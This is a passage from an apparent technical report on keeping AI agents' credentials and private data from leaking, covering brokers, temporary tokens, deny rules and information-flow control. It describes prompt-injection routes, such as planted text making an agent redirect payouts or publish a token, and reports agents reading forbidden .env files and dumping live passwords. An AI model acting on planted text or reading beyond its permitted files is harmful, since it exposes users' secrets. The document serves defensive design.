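These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The large drop for pasted secrets assumes that users stop pasting them, which a vault cannot guarantee. Kenney and colleagues name excessive permissions and prompt injection as the threats that improve least. Their scores support this for excessive permissions, which fall by only a quarter, but not for prompt injection, which falls by about half. These two threats still have the highest remaining scores, which makes sense because a vault does not limit what a key permits, and planted text can influence which action the agent chooses without revealing the key.

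### Brokers from Anthropic, Infisical, Vercel and Cloudflare

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved credentials out of the sandbox in Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. In the original design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker who planted text only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic considered giving the agent tokens with narrower permissions, but that would have meant predicting what Claude could not do with them, and such predictions become less reliable as models improve.

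The table compares the design in Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* with three others.

| Design | What the agent's side holds | Where the real key joins the request | A limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vaults, for environment variables | A placeholder | As the request leaves the sandbox | Programs that use the key to compute a signature fail |
| Infisical's Agent Proxy | A placeholder or no key, plus a token that identifies the agent | On a separate machine in the customer's network, as Infisical recommends | Requests to unlisted services pass through by default |
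| Vercel Sandbox | No key | In a firewall outside the agent's virtual machine | No brokering for Postgres |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | No key | In a small program next to the sandbox | The customer has to write the rules |

Infisical's *Agent Proxy* introduced the product of the same name in July 2026 as the commercial successor to Agent Vault. In its documentation, Infisical recommends the product as protection against accidental exposure as well as theft.

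Restricting the destination also makes a key less useful to a thief. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, points out that any program in a sandbox can copy a key from an environment variable and send it elsewhere for later use. Vercel's firewall attaches the key only to requests for the configured service, so uploading the sandbox's files to an attacker does not give the attacker access to that service.

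The rules can be easy to misread. A Vercel customer can tell the firewall to attach a key only to certain types of request, but other requests to the same service still go through without the key unless the customer adds a final rule that rejects them. Cloudflare's customers can write more detailed controls. *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) includes one short example that rejects every request except GET, the type that normally only retrieves data, and another that chooses a different key for each sandbox.

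Designers also disagree about how far the broker should be from the agent. The healthcare design in *Caging the Agents* (2026) puts the broker in a separate container beside the agent's. Infisical recommends a separate machine, because containers on one machine share an operating system kernel, and a single kernel flaw could expose the keys. A separate machine adds some delay to every call, so Infisical advises keeping it nearby.

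### The March 2026 Internet-Draft

Hartman (2026) proposes a common design for brokers in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. It is an individual proposal that the organisation has not endorsed. Such drafts last at most six months, and this one was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Hartman does not appear to have published a second version.

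The draft describes three ways to give an agent access:

- Proxy: the broker attaches the real key to each request, as in the GitHub example.
- Minting: the broker uses the real key to obtain a temporary token with narrower permissions, and the agent uses that token to call the service directly.
- Wrapping: the broker gives the agent the real key and schedules its cancellation.

Hartman recommends minting wherever the service supports it, because a proxy slows every call and stops all of them if it fails. But with minting, the agent holds a working credential, which could enter the context and the trace. Hartman's preferred design therefore lacks the property that the Corvic test examined. The damage from a leak depends on how soon the credential expires and whether anyone else can use it.

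The draft also divides the broker into two parts, one that decides whether to approve a request but cannot access any keys, and another that handles the keys but makes no decisions. An intruder who takes over one part does not automatically control the other. The agent has to give a reason for each request, but the decision cannot depend on it because a manipulated agent could write a convincing one. The broker only records the reason for later investigation.

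### The confused deputy

A broker that checks only the destination will attach the key to any request for the right service, even if the user never wanted that request. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user named the system's billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

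A misleading request can reach an agent through an email or a web page. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should therefore check each tool call when it happens. Besides confirming that the credential is valid, the system has to establish that the right person authorised this particular action for this task.

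Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let a developer restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the specific values in a call are authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, a compromised model issued a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call because the tool existed and the account number had the right format.

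Models often make such calls in tests. In a related benchmark, planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and 15 flagship models in 18.9%, although some flagship models attempted it much more often. The benchmark counted attempts in a sandbox, so these are not rates of successful theft.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is a program that checks each call against rules the model cannot change. It rejects calls that use unlisted tools, unapproved account numbers or payments above a limit. The program blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that adapted to its refusals, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate check. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was the value "not a number", so even a short list of rules can contain a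 serious error. The developer also has to know the permitted values in advance. This is practical for payout accounts, but checking an email's address against a list does not show whether the email contains something the recipient should not see.

Designers must also decide how much authority each subagent gets. In Anthropic's service, a session's vault credentials apply to every agent in the session, but an agent can use a credential only if its own definition includes the matching connection. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) instead proposes a broker that narrows permissions each time one agent delegates to another, so a manipulated subagent can use only the permissions its own subtask requires.

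### Secrets in the service's answer

Brokers hide the key when a request goes out, but a service can return a secret in its response. Some programs exchange a stored key for a session token, which they use for later requests. Anthropic's vault replaces values only in outgoing requests, so the new token reaches the sandbox in readable form. If the program prints the token, the harness adds it to the context. Anthropic advises customers to make this exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. A Hacker News commenter, sandeepkd, raised the same problem with Agent Vault. The Corvic test did not cover this problem.

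A broker can also write the real key into ordinary content. Suppose planted text tells an agent to post `__github_token__` as a comment on GitHub. The destination is permitted, so a broker that replaces the placeholder anywhere in the request would publish the real token in the comment. The agent could then read the token into its context from the comment. Anthropic lets developers limit replacement to request headers, where most services expect a key. By default, it also replaces placeholders in the request body.

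A correctly configured broker still returns secrets stored in the service it connects to. If a private GitHub repository contains an old configuration file with a password, the agent can fetch the file through the broker and read the password.

### One place for all the keys

An intruder who takes over a broker may gain access to every service that its agents use. Hartman rates this as the only critical threat in his design. Infisical's proxy needs permission to read every secret it supplies and keeps the values for active agents in memory. Hartman cites a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that holds companies' keys for many model providers. Attackers added code that stole keys and passwords from any machine running the affected versions. The wider campaign took more than 300 gigabytes of credentials, according to an estimate Hartman gives.

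A bug in a credential broker can be as harmful as an intruder. Bhinder (2026), in *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, warns that a faulty broker might leak a key, attach the wrong one or allow requests it should block. Bhinder's company, TRM Labs, used Claude Opus 4.8 to write an addition to Agent Vault, then had other agents review the code. They found that the new code accepted a login token at startup without checking it, so a bad token would have failed unnoticed later.

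A single well-protected store is still usually better than credentials scattered across many files. *Caging the Agents* found them in startup files, project folders and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. A central store makes credentials easier to find and replace, and Infisical's proxy applies a new value within about a minute. The old copies also have to be removed. Hartman warns that an agent can bypass the broker if it finds a key in a forgotten file, and recommends blocking direct connections to the services that the broker covers.

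### The data behind the key

A broker does not hide the information that a key unlocks. If a clinic's agent retrieves a patient's record through a broker, the harness sends the record to the model provider with later requests, like any other tool result. A rule that permits only GET requests may prevent the agent from changing the record, but it does not prevent the harness from sending it to the provider.

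The agent may also pass the record on. Vercel warns that data can leak through a permitted domain if the customer doesn't restrict the account used to access it. For example, an agent allowed to post on GitHub could put the record in a public comment, and the broker would attach the key to that request too.

The agent's transcripts contain the patient's record even if the key to the clinic's system never appears in them, so the provider's retention terms matter as much for the record as they would without a broker. Anthropic keeps transcripts from Managed Agents until the customer deletes them, and offers zero data retention only for the self-hosted version.

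## Short-lived tokens and what expiry protects

The broker Hartman prefers gives the agent a working token that expires within minutes or hours. Copies of the token can end up anywhere a password can, including the transcript and the provider's logs, but they stop working when it expires. How much this helps depends on how soon someone finds a copy.

### How a program gets a temporary credential

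Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, issues temporary credentials to programs as well as people. Suppose an agent on a company's build server has to read a folder of test data stored at AWS. An administrator first creates a role, which is a set of permissions with a list of who may use it. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The platform that runs the build server gives the agent's program a signed statement of its identity, for example that it is the test job of a particular project.
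2. The program sends this statement to AWS, names the role and asks for a duration.
3. AWS checks the signature and looks for the identity on the role's list.
4. AWS returns a key identifier, a secret key and a session token, which work together until a stated time.
5. The program signs its requests to AWS with the secret key and attaches the session token.

The program doesn't need a stored password for any of this. It can also send a session policy with its request, and AWS then allows only the actions that both the role and the policy permit. For instance, the role might cover all the company's test data, while the agent's credential gives access to only one folder.

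The lifetimes in the table come from AWS's *AssumeRole* and AWS's *durationSeconds*.

| AWS credential | Minimum | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session for a role | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 to 12 hours, as the administrator chooses |
| Session for a role, requested with another role's temporary credential | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Session for an individual user | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 36 hours |
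| Ordinary access key | None | No expiry | No expiry |

"Temporary" can therefore mean a quarter of an hour or a day and a half.

### The usable interval

A leaked token is usable from the moment someone obtains it until it expires or its owner revokes it, whichever comes first. If someone obtains the token at time a, it expires at e and the owner revokes it at r, then

usable time = max(0, min(e, r) − a).

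Suppose AWS issues a one-hour credential at 10:00, and a badly written script prints it into the agent's context at 10:05. An intruder who finds the trace a year later can't use the credential, because it expired at 11:00. But one watching the live session at 10:10 can use it for 50 minutes, or for ten if the owner revokes it at 10:20. The old keys in Cursor's traces that still worked would have been harmless if they had been short-lived.

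In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, that searched developers' computers for secrets, sometimes using the AI coding agents installed there. According to Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. A short token lifetime gives little protection against someone who steals the token while its owner is using it.

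On AWS, access through a stolen temporary credential can end before the credential expires or continue afterward. An administrator cannot make a role session expire early, but can add a rule that denies its requests. The rule can apply to a single session or to all of the role's sessions issued before a chosen time, in which case legitimate programs have to request new ones. A temporary credential can also be used to request another. A thief with five minutes left might obtain another hour under a second role, if the permissions allow it, and then do the same again. To prevent this, the administrator has to withhold that permission.

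### How quickly thieves try a key

Codatus, a company developing alerts for GitHub settings, reports in *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) that it planted live AWS keys in 75 private repositories and made each repository public for between one minute and 12 hours. The first outsider used a key after six minutes, and most first visits came at around eight minutes. Outsiders used the keys 139 times in all, including 38 times after the repository was private again. Nearly all of them only checked that the key worked, but one also listed the account's machines and databases.

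The delay varies greatly by location. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* gives the fastest times from an experiment by the security company Cybenari: under a minute on npm, 127 seconds on GitHub, 47 hours on a web server and 6.9 days on Docker Hub, where developers share packaged software.

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) measured a later step, the time between an attacker reading a planted AWS key and somebody using it. It was 30 to 105 seconds in six cases and 37 minutes in a seventh. In several cases, the machine that tried the key had never visited the server where it was planted, so the attackers evidently pass keys on. Seven cases are too few for a reliable average, but the speed rules out a person copying keys by hand.

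An attacker can also do serious damage before a short-lived token expires. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that in November 2025 an intruder used stolen test credentials to take full control of a company's cloud account in eight minutes. AWS temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, so a newly issued one with the same permissions could also have given the intruder enough time. Narrower permissions might have stopped the attack.

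Most of these experiments put keys in places that criminals search constantly. To get keys from a provider's logs, an intruder has to break in first and will then find mostly old sessions. Expiry is therefore a strong defence for stored traces but a weak one for a token that an agent publishes on GitHub.

### How long leaked keys keep working

Keys without an expiry date often outlive the projects they were made for. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested secrets that had worked when the company found them on public GitHub in 2022, and over 64% still worked in January 2026. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) found that 88% of 10,616 AWS keys leaked since August 2022 still worked in August 2026. Among the key owners Truffle Security could check, only 13.7% had a newer key. Both companies sell tools for finding secrets.

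Exposed credentials persist on websites too. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, examined about ten million sites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, many of them in code that the sites send to every visitor's browser. The credentials had been public for 12 months on average. The researchers looked back five years at most, so the true average may be higher.

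These figures probably overstate how long a typical leaked key lasts. All three studies counted only keys that worked when first tested, which excludes any that the owners had already revoked. Of the strings that looked like keys for the payment company Stripe, for example, Demir and colleagues found that 42% worked, and most of the rest were revoked keys. Many surviving keys also give access to very little. Spending on the typical AWS account in Truffle Security's sample was three cents in July, which suggests an abandoned experiment. But 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's account, and an intruder would need to find only one of them in old traces.

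### Tokens bound to a holder

A service can also make a stolen token useless before it expires by requiring proof that the sender is its rightful holder. DPoP, a web standard from 2023, does this with a pair of mathematically linked keys:

1. The program creates a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which it can show to anyone.
2. The service that issues the token writes a fingerprint of the public key into it.
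3. For every request, the program uses the private key to sign a short note that contains the request's type, its address and the time.
4. The receiving service rejects the request unless the signature matches the fingerprint in the token.

Someone who finds only the token in a trace cannot sign the note. If a debug line had printed the whole request, the trace would also contain one signed note, but services accept that note only for a short time and only for the same type of request to the same address. A bound token in the Hermes error dumps would have been of little use to anyone who received them.

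Binding a token to a private key gives no protection if the agent can read the key. With AWS's temporary credentials, for example, the program has to sign each request, but the secret signing key arrives with the session token, so a script that prints the whole credential reveals everything a thief needs. The private key has to stay in a security chip that signs without releasing it, or in a separate program that the agent's commands cannot inspect. Even then, binding only makes copies of the token useless. It does not restrict the agent that legitimately uses the token, so the confused deputy problem remains.

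### Renewal credentials

Agents often work for longer than their tokens last, so they need a way to get new ones. Many services issue a second, longer-lived credential for this, called a refresh token. If the agent reads a file containing both tokens, both enter the context, and the expiry time in the formula becomes that of the refresh token. An intruder who finds the trace after three months can use the refresh token to replace the expired one-hour token.

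A leak at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect United States government networks, shows how much access a renewal credential can give. In May 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor had kept the agency's passwords and cloud keys in a public GitHub repository called "Private-CISA". The published accounts blame the contractor and do not mention an AI agent. The repository also held the private key of a GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub to act on an organisation's repositories. GitHub's tokens for such apps expire after an hour, but anyone with the private key can sign a request for another. Ayrey, in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days*, describes how his company, Truffle Security, logged in with the key and the app's number, which was in a neighbouring file. The app could read the source code in all of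 that organisation's repositories and change their settings.

Some services replace the refresh token each time a program uses it, and cancel the whole series if someone reuses an old one. This can expose a theft, but only after the thief or the owner has tried the old token. Leaving renewal to a broker, or to the platform that verifies the program's identity, is safer because the trace then contains only the short-lived token. On a cloud machine, the administrator must also prevent the agent from calling the local address that issues new credentials.

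### Replacing an exposed credential

If a long-lived credential has already entered a context, rotation is the fallback. The order of the steps matters:

1. Stop the leak. In the 40-request session, a developer who changes the password while the agent can still read the configuration file may send the new password to the provider as well.
2. Find out what the credential opens and which programs use it.
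3. Create a replacement and give it to those programs.
4. Disable the old credential and end any sessions that somebody obtained with it.
5. Try the old credential to confirm that the service rejects it.
6. Search the service's logs for unfamiliar use since the exposure.
7. Delete the copies that can be found.

Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds* describes a vendor's experiment in which researchers replaced planted keys every hour and leaked the new ones too. Attackers compromised the new keys at the same rate as before.

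When a password appears in a private trace, the owner can avoid an outage by creating the replacement before disabling the original. AWS, for example, lets each user have two access keys at once, so the owner can move programs to the new key one at a time. When a powerful key appears on public GitHub, the owner should disable it immediately and accept the outage, because strangers may try it within minutes.

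CISA's response shows why rotation takes so long. The agency later said it had acted "within moments" of learning about the repository (Asokan, 2026, *CISA Contractor Left AWS Admin Credentials Exposed on Public GitHub*). The repository came down quickly, but the AWS keys worked for another 48 hours. The GitHub App key still worked on 20 May, five days after the agency's response began, and had stopped working by the next day. On 22 May, KrebsOnSecurity reported that CISA was still replacing other credentials. Ayrey counts more than ten separate rotation procedures across at least six vendors. Six of the exposed tokens had expiry dates, but the earliest was in November 2026, too late to help.

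Owners often don't know where a credential is used. GitGuardian explains that teams copy credentials into build systems, software images and other repositories, then leave them alone for fear of breaking something. On machines hit by one credential-stealing attack, each working secret appeared in about eight places.

Some people delete the visible copy of a credential but don't revoke it. When Demir and colleagues notified the owners of the websites in their study, half of the exposed credentials disappeared from the sites within two weeks, but the owners had revoked only 26% of them. After almost six months, they had revoked 44%. Some owners believed that their keys were safe to publish, and several were wrong about what the keys allowed. The most popular sites revoked fewer keys than moderately popular ones, possibly because they used the same key in more places.

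Much of this delay would be avoided if the service that issued the key revoked it automatically. When GitHub reports an exposed key, AWS instead attaches a policy that blocks some dangerous actions. In Codatus's test, AWS took between 4.5 and 9 hours to do this, and The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* notes that the policy still permits many damaging actions. Truffle Security found 929 users with this restriction whose keys still worked, some at least three years after AWS had flagged them.

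### Information that does not expire

The CISA repository also contained 14 account numbers, the layout of the agency's cloud networks and the settings of its security software. Even if the agency replaces every key, this information stays accurate until it rebuilds the systems described, and as Ayrey points out, anyone who copied the repository still has it. Codatus makes the same point about source code, which can't be un-shared once a repository becomes public by mistake.

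Expiry also does not protect a patient's record that a clinic's agent has already fetched. If the agent fetches the record in the first minute of a 15-minute token, the diagnosis is still in the trace after the token expires. A shorter lifetime would not change this, but limiting the token to one patient would at least keep other patients' records out of the trace.

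## Agent designs that treat reading as a consequential action

Most coding agents ask for approval before they change something but not before they read something. This practice comes from ordinary computing, where reading a file leaves it unchanged, so there is nothing to undo. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant in the Visual Studio Code editor, which can run read-only tools by itself but needs the user's approval for the others.

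In 2025, Claude Code and Codex both restricted reading files less than changing them. Claude Code read and searched project files without asking, but by default it asked before editing a file or running most shell commands. OpenAI's configuration guide for Codex described a read-only mode in which commands could open any file on the disk but could not write files or use the network. This mode kept a command from uploading a file, but the harness could still send the command's output to OpenAI with the next request.

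When an agent uses a hosted model, reading a file means sending it to another company. A developer can usually reverse an unwanted edit with one git command, but cannot recall a file from the provider's logs. Agents that ask for approval only before edits therefore read files without approval, even though reading is harder to undo.

### Deny rules and ignore files

The simplest restriction is a list of files the agent may not open. An example settings file from Anthropic contains these deny rules for Claude Code:

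- `Read(./.env)` blocks a file of environment variables, which often holds keys.
- `Read(./.env.*)` blocks variants such as `.env.production`.
- `Read(./secrets/**)` blocks everything in the `secrets` folder.
- `Bash(curl *)` blocks shell commands that start with `curl`, a program for transferring data.

If the agent tries to open a blocked file with its file reader, the harness refuses before the contents enter the context. Instructing the model not to read a file does not guarantee that its contents stay out. The blog post *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes a developer using Claude through Cursor. His AGENTS.md file, which holds standing instructions for agents, said not to read `.env`, but the agent read it anyway.

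An organisation can deploy deny rules to all its staff, and developers cannot remove them through their own settings. A rule added during a session takes effect without a restart, but anything the agent has already read stays in the context. Teams should also check what their settings allow, since Anthropic's example permits the agent to read `~/.zshrc`, the start-up file for a common shell, where some developers keep API keys.

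A deny rule matches file names, so it can miss the information it is meant to protect. In the 40-request session, the database password might be in `config/database.yml`, which none of the four rules covers. Even if the developer adds that file to the list, its contents can reach the context by other routes. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) point out in *Language-Based Agent Control* that an agent can run a program that opens the file, and that checking the text of a command cannot establish what the program will do. They also cite a fault reported in March 2026, in which Claude Code checked only the first part of some chained commands against its deny list.

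The agent may also see the contents without looking for them. The application's tests load the configuration file, and a failed connection may print the full database address, including the password.

An operating-system sandbox closes more of these gaps because it can stop every program the agent starts from opening the file, however the agent words the command. That includes the application's tests, so the developer has to give them a separate test database whose password protects nothing valuable.

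Some tools have ignore files, such as Cursor's `.cursorignore`, which list files the agent should not access. Auth0, which sells login software, warns in *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* against treating these files as a security boundary, because they limit what the agent reads on its own initiative but not what a developer's code puts into the prompt. In Auth0's example, a notification tool requires a server key as an input, so the developer writes the key into the system prompt. The remedy is to remove the key from the tool's inputs and have the tool's code load it when it runs.

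### How much agents read

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review in November. It instead collected all the computer's environment variables, exposing live passwords. The assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions, and the exposed data included production passwords and human-resources tokens.

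Part of this account comes from the assistant's own admission, which is weak evidence. But the repetition is plausible because a new session starts with an empty context. A warning from an earlier session has no effect unless someone saved it in a file that the harness loads, while a deny rule persists between sessions.

The developer Roleke tested how common such reading is by putting realistic fake secrets into six software projects. He ran each project in an isolated container and asked several coding agents to look around the code and help with setup. Every agent exposed at least one secret in every project on every run. In the Canvas project, agents exposed only one secret on average, possibly because its secrets were spread over several files. The request made it natural to open configuration files, so the result may not hold for other tasks. But developers often ask for help with setup,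 usually when they know least about what the files contain.

Data minimisation means using only the data a task requires. In a typical task from AgentLeak, the benchmark described earlier, an agent that opens the whole record takes in 26 private fields it does not need, or 90% of the total.

Most privacy benchmarks measure a later stage, when the agent discloses data to somebody else. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, survey them:

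| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| AgentDAM | Whether agents minimise data while they carry out tasks on websites |
| PrivacyLens | Whether agents follow in practice the privacy norms they can state |
| CIMemories | Whether agents reuse stored memories about a user only where appropriate |
| SPILLAGE | Whether an agent's clicks, scrolling and navigation reveal private facts |

AgentDAM, published in 2025, comes closest to addressing over-reading, but it judges what an agent does with private data on the website, so an agent could read a user's whole mailbox, type only the necessary address into a form and still do well. SPILLAGE covers less obvious disclosures. For example, an agent may reveal something about its user's health just by opening a shop's page for glucose monitors.

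As Shim and colleagues describe them, none of these benchmarks counts the unnecessary files that reach the model provider. Roleke's test comes closer, but it covers only planted secrets in six projects. A fuller test would list the minimum data each task needs and compare it with everything in the agent's requests.

### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. It can express a policy such as "the agent may read the salary file, but may not post on the web afterwards", which deny rules cannot express because they treat each file separately. Operating systems and programming languages used the method long before agents existed.

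In the simplest design, the labels are levels such as public, internal and secret. The context starts as public and takes the highest label of anything the agent reads. If the agent reads nine public pages and one secret file, the context becomes secret. Before each outgoing action, software outside the model compares the context's label with the destination's clearance and blocks the action if the label is higher.

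A more precise version labels each item with the people who may receive it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use this version in FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. If R(x) is the set of permitted readers of item x, then a context made of items x₁ to xₙ has the readers

R(context) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ),

which means only the people who may read every item. For instance, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may receive text based on both. The software allows a message to a group of recipients D only if D ⊆ R(context), so every recipient must be a permitted reader.

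Suppose Ana, a manager, asks an agent to check the salary file for duplicate payments and then publish a job advert on the company's website. Only Ana and Ben, who runs payroll, may read the salary file.

| Agent's step | Permitted readers of the context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the finished job advert | Everyone | Allow |
| Reads the salary file | Ana and Ben | Allow |
| Emails Ana a list of duplicate payments | Ana and Ben | Allow |
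| Posts the advert on the public website | Ana and Ben | Block, because the public may not read salaries |

The software blocks the advert even if it contains no salaries, because the model wrote it with the salary file in its context and could have included a figure from it. If the agent had published the advert before reading the salary file, both tasks would have succeeded.

Costa and colleagues label each email with its permitted readers, which they infer from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared the email more widely. A wrong label leads to a wrong decision, even if the software that checks it is reliable.

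FIDES also leaves some leaks open because it tracks direct copying but not everything an observer could infer from the agent's choices. If an agent books a large meeting room only after finding a redundancy plan in a file, a colleague who can see the bookings might guess what the file contained. Blocking such inferences would mean forbidding most visible actions after any sensitive read, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

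A second kind of label records whether data is trustworthy. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist from one user request to the next, traces the two kinds to separate traditions in computer security. The Bell–LaPadula model keeps sensitive data away from unauthorised recipients, and the Biba model keeps untrustworthy data from influencing important actions. Most research on agents uses trust labels to stop prompt injection, so published measurements of the drawbacks of labelling reflect that purpose more than privacy.

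### Counting the provider as a recipient

In Ana's example, the harness has already sent the salary file to the model provider by the time the software blocks the web post. FIDES does not prevent this, because Costa and colleagues treat calls to the model as inconsequential and assume that no adversary observes them.

The same rule can cover these calls if the harness counts the provider as a recipient and checks before each request that the provider is in R(context). The salary file, labelled "Ana and Ben", could not enter a hosted model's context unless the provider were added to the label. Costa and colleagues mention that their system could check policies before model calls as well as tool calls, so this would be a small technical change.

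Treating reading as a consequential action would force a company to decide in advance which data each model provider may receive. The company might allow a provider with zero data retention to receive salary data, but not medical records or documents about a planned takeover.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, an experimental system for personal assistants that makes a similar check. GAAP is designed so that users do not have to trust the model or its provider with private data. It keeps items such as a date of birth in a local database, and users refer to them by name. For example, a user can ask whether they can vote "given my age" without typing the age. GAAP asks the user's permission before it shares an item with the model or an outside service, and it saves the answer.

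### FIDES, CaMeL and their costs

FIDES reduces unnecessary blocking by hiding some data from the main model. When a tool returns data that would tighten the context's label, the harness stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. If the user asks the agent to forward three emails, the model can call `send_message` with the name of the variable that holds them, and the harness inserts the text.

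Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed with GPT-4o when it was not under attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, policy enforced | FIDES, policy enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
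| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Enforcement stopped every planted instruction that would have broken the policy, but FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Some failures were deliberate, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how an attacker would take control. Others occurred because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over an ordinary agent under the same policy grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

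Storing data in variables keeps it from the provider only if no hosted model has to read it. To summarise an email, FIDES passes it to a second, "quarantined" model that cannot call tools. In the experiments, this was the same commercial model as the main one, so the provider still received the email. Costa and colleagues classify only about a quarter of AgentDojo's tasks as solvable without any model reading the untrusted text.

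CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. For a request to send Julie a summary of job applicants, the steps are:

1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the applicants' data. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
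2. The harness runs the program and stores the records in a variable.
3. A quarantined model without tools writes the summary.
4. Before sending it, the harness checks which data the summary came from and whether the policy allows Julie to receive it.

CaMeL uses more computation than an ordinary agent. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. Its fixed plan is a larger drawback, because the agent cannot revise the plan after seeing a result. Stanley and colleagues cite a score of zero for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often take unexpected turns, and attribute the score to the fixed plan.

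Stronger models may not eliminate the loss in completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to teams of agents and found that this loss tended to shrink as models improved. But Stanley and colleagues found that the original CaMeL did much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5, so they used GPT-5 for their comparison. Different software and tasks may explain the disagreement.

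### Designs from 2026

Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, lets an agent read data and then decide what to do next. The agent writes each step as a program, and a type checker rejects any program that uses a forbidden operation. Reading data tightens the label of the agent's current task, which limits its later actions. On AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies enforced.

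GAAP also allows the agent to revise its plan. In tests that assumed the user approved every disclosure, it did about as well as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn. Running both benchmarks cost $80.78, compared with $28.25 for the unprotected agent, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. Much of the extra cost came from planning for situations that never occurred.

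GAAP also records what it has disclosed. If an agent gives an airline the user's passport number and later downloads the booking confirmation, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing that number. It would therefore prompt the user before emailing the confirmation to a friend, even in a separate task days later.

FlowSeal, the system Shim and colleagues designed, checks each proposed message instead of blocking everything that follows a sensitive read. It labels records by their origin and intercepts each attempt to write or share something. If necessary, a separate model call compares the message with the protected records. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative, which relied on prompts. A check like this could let Ana's job advert through. However, it depends on a model's judgement, and if that model is hosted, its provider also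 receives the protected records.

All these systems suit agents with a fixed set of well-described tools. Stanley and colleagues note that coding agents are harder to track because they write shell scripts as they go. A label on `config/database.yml` helps little if the harness cannot trace a test's error message back to that file. A sandbox that keeps the file out of reach is therefore a more practical starting point for coding agents.

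### Labels that only tighten

Each new document an agent reads can reduce the set of people allowed to receive its context, but can never expand it. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and each document is open to a random 80 of them. After k documents, the expected number of people who may receive the context is 100 × 0.8ᵏ, which is about 11 after ten documents and about one after 20. Real permissions overlap more than random ones, since the same team can usually read the same files, but a long session could still leave the agent unable to send anything to anyone without violating permissions.

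*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. It suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries from each source, so that a job advert would count as containing almost nothing from the salary file. Such estimates would allow more useful actions, but they could be wrong, and even a small amount of information can do harm, such as the single bit that reveals whether someone has cancer.

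Separating tasks is a more conservative remedy. If Ana's agent checks the salaries in one session and publishes the advert in another, the second session never has the salary file in its context. None of the tasks in Stanley and colleagues' own set of 20 failed because labels had spread too far, partly because GAAP's plans select which results return to the model. A day-long coding session would be a harder test.

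### Asking without asking too often

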